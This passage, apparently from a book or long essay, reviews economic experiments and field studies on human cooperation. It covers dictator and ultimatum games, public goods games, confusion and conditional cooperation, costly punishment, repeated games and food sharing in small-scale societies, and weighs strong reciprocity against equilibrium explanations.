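| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | 25% |
| Same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | 40% |

A dictator who gives $1 in the ordinary version prefers a split of $9 for herself and $6 for the other player to one of $10 and $5. She can still choose the $9 and $6 split when she is also allowed to take money from him. If she cared only about how much each player ends up with, she would have no reason to stop giving.

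List suggests that the taking options change the norm. When dictators can only give, keeping everything is the meanest choice available, and an experimenter who has just given them $5 is asking whether they want to share it. Once they can also take from the other player, keeping only their own money looks fairly decent. A wish to look unselfish would explain this just as well as obedience to a norm, and List doesn't claim to have separated the two.

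The effect seems solid. Nicholas Bardsley had already found it in an experiment where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel reported no significant effect of taking options, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann reran his analysis in 2014 and found that these options do reduce giving. In another experiment, in which players first earned their money, the share who gave fell from about 75 to about 35 per cent when they could also take.

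However, the last column of the table suggests that these results are less damaging to the prosocial side than they first appear. It shows how far dictators stopped short of the most selfish choice, as a share of the money they controlled. This share hardly changes across the first three versions, because dictators who could take money gave much less but also left money they could have taken. The average hides large differences between people, since at least half of those who could take up to $5 of unearned money took $4.50 or more.

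When the players had earned their money, 66 per cent of dictators neither gave nor took. The natural explanation is that they respected the other player's property, since earning the money hadn't made him any poorer or more deserving of sympathy.

Much larger samples also point to a norm against taking. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions. In these games the recipient starts with all the money and the dictator decides how much to take, so the possible outcomes are the same as in an ordinary dictator game. Dictators left the recipient about 35.5 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent when they started with the money themselves. Flage also describes an experiment by Korenok and colleagues in which a large majority of dictators preferred a giving game to a taking game with the same payoffs, and would give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking.

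Research on taking games spans 16 countries, though much of it comes from the United States. Participants from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, left recipients more than participants from OECD countries did. So restraint in taking is not limited to students in rich countries, although the comparison can't show whether participants outside the OECD cared more about others or followed stricter norms.

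Describing an experiment differently can change how people treat strangers. In their one-shot games, Brodbeck and colleagues activated the moral idea of either unity or proportionality, through how they described the experiment's goal or with cues too brief to notice consciously. People primed with unity treated the other player as they treated themselves, while those primed with proportionality gave the other player less than they gave themselves. Neither idea made any difference in a similar game without another person. This suggests that people bring several norms to the laboratory and apply whichever one the situation calls to mind, much as Binmore says.

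### Chips at a bus stop

Everyone in these experiments knew that researchers were studying their choices. In 2013 Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer published a dictator game whose players didn't know. At bus stops in Las Vegas, a man in a hurry to get to the airport gave a stranger casino chips worth $20, while a second man, also working for the researchers, stood nearby. In one version, the first man mentioned that the stranger could share the chips with the second. Nobody shared any in either version. People who were told that it was an experiment gave about as much as people do in laboratories.

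This is strong evidence that taking part in an experiment makes people generous, either because they want to look good or because they think sharing is what the task requires. It is weaker evidence that people don't care about strangers. The second man had no better claim to the chips than anyone else in Las Vegas. Someone with a w of 0.5 would also have kept the chips, because each dollar she gave up would have brought him only a dollar.

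A reader commenting on *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a fairer test. A man in a hurry would ask two bystanders who wanted his chips, wait for both to say yes, and then give them all to one. An objection in the same thread was that this would create social pressure to share. It would, and the problem is a general one. When the other person has a claim to the money, there is a norm that the dictator should share it, and without such a claim only unusually strong concern for him would lead her to share.

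Guala (2010), in *Cooperation in and out of the lab*, points out that fair behaviour can be real in a laboratory and still depend on mechanisms that rarely operate outside it. He thinks that Binmore is right to doubt strong reciprocity, but that laboratory evidence doesn't support Binmore's own explanation either, including his claim that players eventually settle on an equilibrium. The many-round experiments in the next section test that claim more directly.

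### Raising the stakes

In 31 experiments that varied the stakes, with 3,233 participants in all, dictators gave a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger, while ultimatum offers hardly changed. A small fall in the share still means a much larger gift. A dictator who gives 28 per cent of $10 gives away $2.80, and one who gives 25 per cent of $100 gives away $25. This counts against the idea that dictators are just paying a small fixed amount to feel or look generous, because they would then give a much smaller share of a large sum.

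Fehr and Henrich similarly note that responders in an Indonesian ultimatum game still refused low offers when the sum was worth three months' income to the players. American students also refused low offers when the sum was $100. But few proposers in such games make very low offers, so researchers had little evidence of how people respond to them when the stakes are high.

In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran an ultimatum game in villages in north-east India, with far larger stakes than in earlier experiments. They encouraged proposers to make low offers. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to refuse offers of the same percentage, and at the highest stakes they refused hardly any. Anger at unfairness seems to be real, but most people will give up only a limited amount of money to act on it.

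### What survives the controls

Supporters of strong reciprocity can reply that most of these controls apply to the wrong game. A recipient in a dictator game has done nothing to earn kindness or provoke anger, so a strong reciprocator has no reason to reward or punish him. None of the experiments with exits, ignorance or taking explains why responders refuse unfair offers, or why second movers repay cooperation they could exploit. This reply is good, but it defends a motive that depends on how the other person has behaved. That motive gives people with power little reason to be generous to someone who has had no chance to do anything for them.

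They can also reply that they already counted wanting to follow a norm for its own sake as a prosocial motive, as Gintis did. But a dictator who shares because she wants a fair outcome has a prosocial motive, while one who shares because the situation seems to call for it may not. List's results suggest that the second kind is common, since so many of his dictators stopped giving when the range of choices changed.

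Norms can also reduce generosity. Some students in the exit experiments said afterwards that a person ought to keep all $10 and that others expected this. Dana and colleagues suspect that many more dictators would give if each dollar they gave up brought the recipient four, because it would then be clear what a decent person should do. Concern for others would have the same effect, since anyone who valued a dollar for the recipient at more than a quarter of a dollar for themselves (w above 1/4) would give.

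They also accept that some people really care about strangers' welfare, and two results give a rough idea of how many. Just over half of the dictators gave something when the recipient would never know there had been a game. In the experiment on ignorance, over a third still chose the equal split when they had an easy excuse not to, which is what people with a w above 1/4 would do. Each figure comes from fewer than 25 people, and neither experiment removed every other motive. Some dictators may have been thinking of the experimenter, or of what they would think of themselves.

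Dana and colleagues recall Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder the king and take his throne. They suggest that invisibility frees people to act unjustly more than invincibility does. If everyone could see Gyges but no one could punish him, he might still have held back because he cared what people thought of him. A dictator in an ordinary experiment is in much the same position. The recipient can't punish her and doesn't know her name, but he knows that someone decided how much he would get, and for many dictators that is enough to make them share.

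## Repeated experiments: concern for others, strategy or learning

Unlike players in a one-shot game, players in a repeated game can learn from experience and react to what others do, which makes it harder to tell why they cooperate and why they stop.

In a common version of the public goods game, each of four players gets 20 units of money per round and decides how much to contribute. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and shares them equally, so every unit contributed returns 0.4 to each player, including the contributor. If everybody contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 units. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. Each unit a player contributes costs her 0.6 and gives the other three 1.2 in total, so concern for them would make her contribute only if she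 valued a unit of their money more than half as much as a unit of her own (w above 1/2).

Most groups contribute a fair amount at first and then contribute less. Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, report that players in their earlier experiments contributed 40 to 50 per cent of their money at first and about 15 per cent by the sixteenth and last round. By then most players contributed nothing, but about 4 per cent still contributed everything.

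Most real players behave neither like selfish players who understand the game nor like players with a fixed w above 1/2. Selfish players would contribute nothing from the start. They know which round is the last and have no reason to contribute in it, so they have no reason to contribute in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Players with a fixed w above 1/2 would go on contributing whatever happened.

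### Disappointed cooperators or confused investors

One explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr tested this in 2001 by asking players how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) reports that in this and a later experiment, about half the players were willing to contribute only if others did, and about 30 per cent never contributed.

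The conditional cooperators rarely offered more than they expected from others, and they often offered less. Even a group made up entirely of such people would become less cooperative over time. If everyone contributes 90 per cent of what the others contributed in the previous round, an average contribution of 50 per cent in the first round falls to about 22 per cent by the ninth.

The other explanation is that players mostly want money but don't realise at first that contributing loses them money. They start by contributing a middling amount, notice that they earn more when they contribute less, and lower their contributions.

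An ordinary experiment can't easily separate these explanations, because players see both what the others contributed and what they earned themselves. When groupmates contribute less, a player's earnings fall too, so someone who contributes to reciprocate and someone who contributes in the hope of earning more would both cut back.

### Computers and black boxes

One way to separate them is to replace the other people with computers, which can't benefit from anyone's contribution. Houser and Kurzban did this in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* (2002) and estimated that confusion accounted for about half of all cooperation in the ordinary game, and for more of it in early rounds than in later ones. They concede that people might have contributed to the computers to save the experimenter money, but I doubt many players thought of this. Their estimate also leaves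 about half of the cooperation unexplained by confusion.

Burton-Chellew and West went further and hid the game from players. They told players to put virtual coins into a "black box" that would give uncertain returns. The box linked each player to others in a public goods game, but players didn't know this, so none of them could have been trying to help or punish anyone. Average contributions still fell from 40 or 50 per cent to about 15 per cent, much as in the ordinary game.

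This shows that trial and error is enough to produce the usual decline, but not that it does so when people know they are in a group. People who know nothing about a black box might well start near the middle, and people who know the rules might start there for another reason. Burton-Chellew and West accept that the similarity alone doesn't confirm their explanation, but think anyone who rejects the explanation has to call the similarity a coincidence.

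They also found that players learn much more slowly when their own choice has less effect on their earnings. In groups of three where each coin returned 0.4 to every player, the average final contribution was 3 coins out of 20. When each coin returned 0.8, or when the group had twelve members, the average was still about 10. With 40 rounds instead of 16, and computers as hidden partners, final contributions in these two versions fell to about 6 and 5 coins respectively.

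Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published public goods games and found the same relationship, with slower declines in larger groups and in games with higher returns. They attribute this to slower learning. But people who cared about one another would also cooperate more readily under these conditions. In a group of three with a return of 0.4, a player needs a w above 0.75 to contribute. Raising the return to 0.8 lowers this threshold to 0.125, and raising the group size to twelve while keeping the return at 0.4 lowers it to about 0.14. So we can't tell from the comparison whether people were slow to learn or had better reasons to give.

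One result counts against the second possibility. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, found that people who made a single decision did not contribute significantly more when the return was higher. If they had been weighing others' gains against their own losses, more of them should have contributed at the higher return. Their choices weren't random, and only 2.8 per cent said they hadn't fully understood the task. They may have been following a rough norm about how much a decent person gives.

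Results from experiments in which contributing is profitable are harder to explain by any ordinary social motive. When each unit contributed returns more than one unit to the contributor, selfish and generous people should both contribute everything. Many players contribute less than that at first, and their contributions then rise only moderately. Most of these players seem more likely to have misunderstood the game than to have held back on purpose to finish ahead of their groupmates.

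### Separating earnings from other people's choices

Critics of these methods can argue that people may behave differently when an experimenter changes or hides the game. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) therefore kept the ordinary game and changed only what players saw after each round. Their 616 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, played nine rounds in fixed groups of four.

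| What players saw after each round | Groups | Average fall per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Their own earnings and the group's contributions | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |
| The group's contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |

Contributions fell by an average of 2.4 points per round in the 237 published games. In Lausanne, they fell from 49 to 18 per cent among players who saw only their earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent among those who saw only contributions.

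The most revealing comparison is between the second and third rows of the table. A player who understands the rules and sees how much everyone contributed can work out her own earnings, so showing them to her shouldn't change her behaviour. But contributions fell almost twice as fast when players saw their earnings. The simplest explanation is that many players hadn't understood how contributing affected their income. The display may also have drawn attention to money and away from fairness, which would have a similar effect even on players who understood the game.

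Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing other people's contributions small or negligible, which I think is too strong. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster among players who saw others' contributions than among players who saw nothing. Only 21 groups saw nothing, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from a decline 0.45 points slower to one 2.17 points faster. The upper end is larger than the estimated effect of seeing earnings.

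Each player also made one decision with three computers before the nine rounds and another afterwards. The computers chose at random, and nobody else gained or lost by the player's choice. In the first test, 82 per cent of players contributed something and the average contribution was 41 per cent, not far below what they then contributed to real people. In the second test, the average was between 27 and 35 per cent, depending on what players had seen during the game. It fell most among players who had been shown their earnings.

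These tests are strong evidence of confusion, but one result doesn't fit. Players who saw only their earnings contributed 18 per cent in their last round with other people, then at least 27 per cent with computers. If they had only learnt that contributing loses money, they should have contributed just as little with computers. Perhaps they had been retaliating against their groupmates, or treated new partners as a fresh start.

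At the end, players answered two questions. The first was whether someone who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should base her contribution on what others contribute. The correct answer is no, because she loses 0.6 on each unit she contributes whatever others contribute, but only 25 per cent got it right. The second was about their motives. Of the 568 asked, 54 per cent said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, 28 per cent to avoid unequal outcomes, 12 per cent to help the group even at their own expense, and 6 per cent to make more than others. They answered after nine rounds in which cooperation had mostly declined, so some may have started with kinder motives than they reported.

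### Whether conditional cooperators stay conditional

If disappointment explains the decline, players' beliefs about others should change while their willingness to reciprocate stays the same. Fischbacher and Gächter found evidence for this in 2010. They could predict contributions fairly well from what players expected others to contribute and how players said they would respond to others' contributions. But they asked each player about those responses only once, either before or after ten rounds of play.

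Andreozzi and colleagues had 134 students at the University of Trento play ten rounds of a two-person game with changing partners. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer none, half or all of them. The partner received three times the amount transferred, the same ratio as in our donation game. In every round, before learning who would move first, each player stated how she would respond to each possible transfer.

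Fifty-four players began by matching whatever the first mover did, but only 16 of them still chose this most often in the last five rounds. Of the 35 who began by transferring nothing in every case, 27 mostly continued to do so. Many reciprocators became unconditional defectors, and almost nobody did the reverse.

Andreozzi and colleagues tested whether reciprocators gave up because they discovered how selfish other people were. They told some of the first movers how their partners would have responded to every possible transfer. This made no difference to how quickly reciprocators gave up, which suggests that most of them were learning about their own payoffs. They weren't learning the basic rules, because they had already answered all the comprehension questions correctly and practised against computers. Andreozzi and colleagues suggest that people may also need to learn their own preferences.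 A player might discover, for instance, that she doesn't much mind taking advantage of a stranger.

The same researchers mention experiments that better support the conditional explanation. When experimenters group cooperative players together, cooperation stays high until the end. A confused player in such a group could still earn more by contributing less, so learning alone should have reduced contributions there too. A sceptic could answer that the most cooperative players are also the most confused, so grouping them puts the slowest learners together.

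### Explaining the game more clearly

If people cooperate only because they are confused, they should stop when someone explains how to make the most money. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tested this in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* with 93 students in Munich. They told about half the students that contributing nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and explained why. These students still contributed an average of 7.5 out of 20 units over ten rounds, compared with 9.1 among those who got the standard instructions. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the share of conditional cooperators was similar in both conditions.

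The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of confusion. Without statistical adjustments, it could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 units or more. The extra explanation also didn't significantly improve players' answers to the comprehension questions, so it may not have removed much confusion. But players who received it still gave away over a third of their money after reading exactly how to avoid the loss, and it is hard to believe that all of them misunderstood.

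In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave people more training and then compared how they played with humans and with computers. People contributed significantly more when playing with humans, which Wang and colleagues see as evidence that social preferences, not confusion, play the crucial role.

Two groups of researchers disagreed with Wang and colleagues. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that after all this training, 74 per cent of players in one of the two experiments still gave the wrong answer to a question much like the one in Lausanne. Wang and colleagues had relied on an easier question, which asked how much a player should contribute to maximise her income if the others contributed 30 units in total. A player could correctly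 answer zero and still believe that her contribution would influence the others' contributions in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, and that their players still contributed substantial amounts to computers. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, answer that researchers should try to minimise confusion, not use it to explain cooperation.

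Some confusion did remain after the training, as the critics say. But the extra money that people gave to humans is evidence of something besides confusion, because the same rules applied in both conditions. The dispute now seems to be mainly about how much of the giving is due to confusion, which probably depends on the instructions and on how long people play.

### Paying to punish

In experiments published in 2000 and 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players see what each groupmate had contributed and then pay to reduce that person's earnings. Contributions rose when players could punish and fell when they couldn't. People punished free riders even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups so that punishers would never meet the same person again.

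Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, found in three such experiments that players spent more on punishing someone the further that person's contribution fell below their own. Fairly mild punishment is enough to deter a selfish player. Suppose a group has four members, each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every member, and each unit spent on punishment takes three from the offender. A player who holds back one unit gains 0.6, but she loses more than that if each of the other three spends at least 0.07 units on punishing her for it.

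This helps to explain why selfish people contribute, but not why anyone pays to punish a stranger. Binmore could attribute such punishment to habits from everyday life, which he would expect to fade, but the experiments were probably too short to test whether they do. For now, these results favour strong reciprocity, as do refusals of offers in ultimatum games.

Wanting to punish isn't always prosocial, though. In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the punishment game with students in cities around the world. In Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly punished people who had contributed less than they had. In Athens and Muscat, among other places, they also often punished people who had contributed as much or more, and allowing punishment did little to increase contributions. This antisocial punishment was more common where people were more tolerant of offences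 such as tax evasion and where the rule of law was weaker.

Some of this punishment is probably revenge by free riders who think generous players have punished them, and rivalry may be another motive. Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, had 80 people play for fixed prizes, the largest of which went to whoever finished with the most money, and showed everyone the others' earnings so far. Contributions didn't rise when punishment became possible, and how much people contributed had no significant effect on how much they punished or were punished. In the last two rounds, players who had earned less punished more. They may have wanted to catch up, and the prizes gave them a selfish reason to try.

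Both schools have trouble explaining antisocial punishment. Strong reciprocators are supposed to punish people who break norms of cooperation, not people who exceed them. The folk theorem allows equilibria in which people punish anyone who contributes too much, but it also allows nearly everything else, so it gave no reason to expect such punishment in Athens but not in Boston. Hetzer and Sornette leave antisocial punishment out of their model. They conclude that a dislike of having less than others can evolve in a population of selfish agents and that it motivates punishment in the laboratory. But their model measures evolutionary success by how much an agent earns compared with others, which makes it fairly easy for a dislike of falling behind to evolve.

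### Games with an uncertain end

These experiments don't test the folk theorem well, because players know how many rounds there will be. To test it, experimenters have a computer decide after each round whether the same pair will play again, with a fixed probability that both players know. Nobody can identify the last round in advance, so cooperation doesn't have to unravel, and the probability of another round serves as the discount factor δ.

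In one of the first experiments, which Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan published in 1978, cooperation in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 per cent when the probability of another round rose from about 10 to about 90 per cent. But players played just one repeated game at each probability, so they had little opportunity to learn.

Later experimenters let people play many repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 players and estimated how Roth and Murnighan's results would have changed with experience. The payoffs have the same proportions as in our donation game, so giving can be an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3. The table gives the estimated share of players who cooperate in the first round of a game.

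| Probability of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners pay little attention to the chance of another round. With experience, they cooperate less when another round is unlikely and more when it is likely. So the decline in cooperation in ordinary public goods games doesn't mean that learning always reduces cooperation. As people learn what benefits them, they cooperate more if cooperation is in their interest. This supports Binmore's view, which Guala questioned, that players with enough experience tend to move towards an equilibrium.

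The predicted threshold matters, but it is less sharp than the theory might suggest. In experiments where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium for selfish players, the share who cooperated in the first round fell from 34 per cent in their first game to 14 per cent in their seventh. Where it could be an equilibrium, the share went from 51 to 49 per cent, so about half the experienced players still defected at once. This contradicts economists who assume that people will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it. It doesn't refute the folk theorem, because defecting for ever is also an equilibrium.

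Much of the variation seems to come from players' doubts about their partners. The usual threshold assumes that Ann is sure Bob will play grim trigger. Suppose she thinks he might instead keep in every round. If she gives and he keeps, she loses 1 before she can react. In the donation game, she should give only if her probability that he plays grim trigger is at least

(1 − δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 1/3 she must be certain, at δ = 0.5 she needs a probability of 50 per cent, and at δ = 0.9 less than 6 per cent is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation was generally high only where it made sense even for players with serious doubts about their partners. In one experiment with δ = 0.875 and a small loss from cooperating alone, 86 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. In another with δ = 0.75, the loss from cooperating alone was eight times the gain from cooperating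 together, and hardly anyone cooperated, although cooperation could have been an equilibrium there too.

Doubt about whether others will reciprocate can't explain all defection. In the table, about a fifth of experienced players still defect when the probability of another round is 89.5 per cent, although a 6 per cent chance of meeting a reciprocator should be enough to make them cooperate. These players either believe the chance is even lower or don't base their decision on this calculation.

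Experiments that hold the expected length constant test the logic more directly. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) found that people cooperated significantly more in prisoner's dilemmas with an uncertain end than in equally long ones with a known end. Groups seem to respond differently. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, Lugovskyy and colleagues found in 2015 that an uncertain end did not raise average contributions to a public good, although contributions fell more from the first round to the last when players knew the game's length. This fits the earlier argument that repeated play sustains cooperation more easily in pairs.

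Cooperation below the threshold gives some idea of how much concern for others remains once people have learnt the game. When the probability of another round is 10.5 per cent, about a fifth of players still cooperate in their fifteenth game. Even if such a player were sure of meeting a reciprocator, she would need a w of about 0.24 for cooperation to make sense. Some of these players may still be confused, so probably fewer than a fifth care that much about their partner.

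### Which results the theories predicted

Repeated-game theorists made the clearest advance prediction. They derived the threshold before anyone tested it, and experienced players do cooperate much less below it than above it. The theory was worse at predicting how much people would cooperate above it. Dal Bó and Fréchette took the idea of allowing for doubt from existing work on other games, but they developed their measure of it in 2011, when they already had results to explain.

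The simplest theories of concern for others failed to predict conditional cooperation. Katuščák and Miklánek explain in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* (2018) that if people contributed out of plain altruism, or because giving felt good, they would contribute the same amount whatever the others did. Theories of reciprocity and of dislike of inequality did imply conditional cooperation, and economists had published both by 1999, before Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr measured it. But researchers who used these theories to explain the decline in contributions also assumed that players' willingness to reciprocate was stable, which was not the case in Trento.

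Economists proposed both explanations after they knew that contributions declined, so neither explanation gets much credit for fitting the decline. Learning theorists later made a risky prediction, that showing people earnings they could have worked out for themselves would speed up the decline, and it held in Lausanne. But if confusion were the whole explanation, the Munich students who had read how to maximise their income would have contributed almost nothing, and they contributed more.

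## Field evidence from small-scale societies and everyday life

Most players in these experiments grew up with shops, wages and police. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm, hunt and fish in the Peruvian Amazon. Their most common offer was 15 per cent of the money, and recipients refused only one offer in 21. Many recipients thought they had just been unlucky to be given that role, and saw no reason to turn down free money.

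### Fifteen societies

Henrich and a group that included Boyd, Bowles, Fehr and Gintis then organized similar experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published the first results in 2001. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in industrial countries usually average a little over 40 per cent. The Machiguenga and a few other peoples accepted almost any offer, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half. In their societies a large gift puts the recipient in the giver's debt, so people have good reason to be wary of accepting one.

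Players often seemed to treat the game as something familiar. When Orma herders in Kenya played a public goods game, they named it after harambee, the Kenyan custom of collecting contributions for a school or a road. In Lamalera, whale hunting requires a large crew, and detailed rules determine who gets which part of the animal.

The researchers ranked the societies by how much people traded in markets and by how much they gained from working with people outside their families. Together the rankings accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers between societies. A player's age, sex and wealth predicted very little about what they offered. But the rankings relied partly on the fieldworkers' judgement, and 15 societies is a small sample.

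In a 2010 follow-up, Henrich and colleagues measured market integration more carefully, as the share of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. They also recorded whether players belonged to a world religion (Islam or Christianity). Market integration and world religion were each associated with higher offers. Their estimates imply that people who buy all their food and follow a world religion give about 23 percentage points more in a dictator game, and about 20 points more in an ultimatum game, than people who buy none and follow a local religion.

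People were not randomly assigned to markets or religions, so fair dealing may have come first, since traders prefer customers they can trust. The motive behind the association with religion is also unclear, because believers may think that God is watching even when a game is anonymous. In 2016 Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues reported an experiment in which 591 people from eight communities privately allocated coins between a distant stranger of their own religion and either themselves or someone local. People who thought their god knew more and punished more gave the stranger more. Fear of divine punishment is a self-interested reason to be fair, although economists would not include it in the game's payoffs.

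### What an offer measures

An ultimatum offer depends on what the proposer expects the other player to refuse. A purely selfish proposer who offers half keeps 50 per cent for certain. If he offers 20 per cent, he keeps 80 per cent unless the other player refuses. He should therefore offer half only if he thinks the chance that the lower offer will be refused is above 37.5 per cent. Selfish proposers in Lamalera and among the Machiguenga could make very different offers because they expected different responses. The dictator games in the follow-up avoid this problem because the recipient cannot refuse, but average gifts still ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly half.

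In *Reciprocity*, a working paper later published in revised form, Guala (2010) objects that these were laboratory games with unusual participants. The players knew they were in an experiment and faced choices that were probably quite unfamiliar, whereas people in a natural field experiment make their usual kinds of choices without knowing that anyone is studying them. The players may have followed habits from daily life, as Binmore would expect. Guala doesn't think this objection is decisive, because fair offers and refusals also persist when people play the ultimatum game for several rounds.

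The Hadza show how hard it is to judge generosity from one kind of evidence. They share meat widely, which suggests unusual generosity, yet their most common ultimatum offer was only 20 per cent, which suggests stinginess. Perhaps they share in camp because others expect it and can see what they have, so an anonymous game gave them a rare chance to keep something.

Differences between societies may not always reflect differences in culture, either. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace ran a public goods game in 16 villages of one people, the Pahari Korwa of central India, and found large differences between villages despite their shared culture. They attributed much of this variation to each village's size and circumstances.

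This variation fits poorly with the idea that evolution gave everyone the same concern for others. If people everywhere had the same w and the same dislike of inequality, average gifts in private dictator games should be fairly similar, after allowing for poverty. Advocates of strong reciprocity answer that people share a capacity to internalize norms, but the norms differ. Binmore can answer that each society has settled on its own equilibrium and that players apply the local rule to an unfamiliar game. Both answers fit the results well, but each school gave its answer after seeing the variation, and either could have fitted a different pattern. The two schools disagree about what would happen if the Machiguenga and the Lamalerans played anonymous games long enough to learn that the local rule brought them nothing, and one-shot games can't settle that disagreement.

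### Who gets the meat

Researchers have measured food sharing among foragers more closely than any other kind of everyday cooperation. They have four main explanations for it. A hunter may feed his relatives, feed people who will later feed him, give in to people who demand a share, or give meat away to show what a good hunter he is.

The third explanation, which Nicholas Blurton Jones called tolerated theft, depends on how quickly people get full. Suppose a hunter has ten portions of meat and his neighbour has none, and that a person's first portion is worth 1 to him, his second 1/2, his third 1/3 and so on. The hunter's tenth portion is worth only 0.1 to him but 1 to the neighbour, so the neighbour will try much harder to get it than the hunter will to keep it. The same is true of the next few portions, so the men end up with five each even if neither is kind or remembers who gave what.

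Concern for others would produce less sharing than this. A hunter with a w of 0.2 would willingly give up one of the ten portions, and a hunter with a w of 0.5 would give up three. He would divide the meat equally without pressure only if he cared about his neighbour nearly as much as about himself. Equal sharing in a forager camp is therefore weak evidence that people care greatly about each other, particularly if they also hide food, as anthropologists have often observed.

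Some sharing responds to what others have done. Michael Gurven and colleagues found that among the Ache of Paraguay, people who had produced and shared more than average received more food, from more people, when they were ill or injured. This is a kind of insurance that rewards generosity long after the food is shared. In 2013 Adrian Jaeggi and Gurven pooled data from 32 populations of humans and other primates. Individuals tended to give more to those who gave to them, after allowing for kinship and pressure from scroungers. Reciprocity, kinship and scrounging had about equally strong effects.

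The evidence on signalling comes mainly from the Meriam, who live on an island in the Torres Strait. Meriam men hunt turtles for public feasts and keep none of the meat. Eric Smith, Rebecca Bliege Bird and Douglas Bird found that these hunters had more children than other men. That fits the idea that hunting shows a man's quality to possible mates and allies, but men who were already healthier or better connected might both hunt turtles and have more children.

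Brian Wood and Frank Marlowe reported in 2013 that a Hadza man's own household got considerably more of the food he brought home than other households did. Researchers once thought that Hadza hunters had little control over who ate their kills, which fits explanations of sharing as tolerated theft or signalling. Kinship, reciprocity, pressure to share and display all seem to matter, to degrees that vary with the food and the people, and all but kinship are incentives or ways of getting something in return.

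### How small societies deal with cheats

Players in laboratory experiments often pay to punish free riders, and advocates of strong reciprocity regard this as some of their best evidence. In *Reciprocity*, Guala (2012) accepts that these experiments measure a real motive but denies that they show how people sustain cooperation in ordinary life. He finds almost no sign there of individuals punishing free riders at their own expense.

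His main evidence from foragers comes from Polly Wiessner's study of 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa. Most of the punishment was verbal. She estimated that 8 per cent of the episodes had bad consequences for the punishers, a figure that includes strained friendships and the departure of a group member. Physical confrontation occurred in 2 per cent and never caused a serious injury. None of the cases that went badly for the punisher involved someone who had failed to share or had lived off others' work. The Hadza generally deal with a lazy or stingy companion by moving camp.

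Guala also retells a story from Colin Turnbull's account of the Mbuti, who hunt in the forests of the Congo by driving animals into a long line of nets. A man called Cephu secretly put his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. The others mocked him, and one told him that if he was too important to hunt as their equal, he could leave. Cephu's band of three or four families was too small to hunt alone, so he apologized, and the others took all his meat. Later that evening one of them brought him some food.

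This punishment benefited the people who carried it out, because they ate the meat. It also depended on Cephu's need for the group. If he had been able to fill his own nets, the invitation to leave would have been no threat.

Larger communities have often set up institutions that make punishment worthwhile for the punisher. Marco Casari studied the written charters by which more than 200 villages in the Italian Alps managed their common pastures between about 1200 and 1800. Guards watched the fields and kept a third of each fine. The charters also restricted the sale of grazing rights, so families expected to deal with one another for generations. Small and remote villages were less likely to adopt a charter, presumably because neighbours there could watch each other.

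Guala thinks people have good reason to avoid punishing alone, because the offender may retaliate. Most laboratory games don't allow retaliation. In experiments that do, punished players retaliate for about a quarter of the punishments, and cooperation falls to roughly the level it reaches without any punishment.

Gintis and Fehr (2012), in *The social structure of cooperation and punishment*, reply that severe punishment is rare because strong reciprocity is so widespread. Most American taxpayers never pay a penalty for evasion, but nobody concludes that penalties don't matter. They add that criticism works because people feel shame, and collective punishment works because individuals are willing to take part in it.

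Advocates of strong reciprocity are right that an effective threat seldom needs carrying out. But the same is true of the threats that purely selfish players make in the folk theorem, so the rarity of punishment can't favour either side. Guala complains that these advocates used to present costly punishment as an established fact about small societies, and now say that we shouldn't expect to see much of it.

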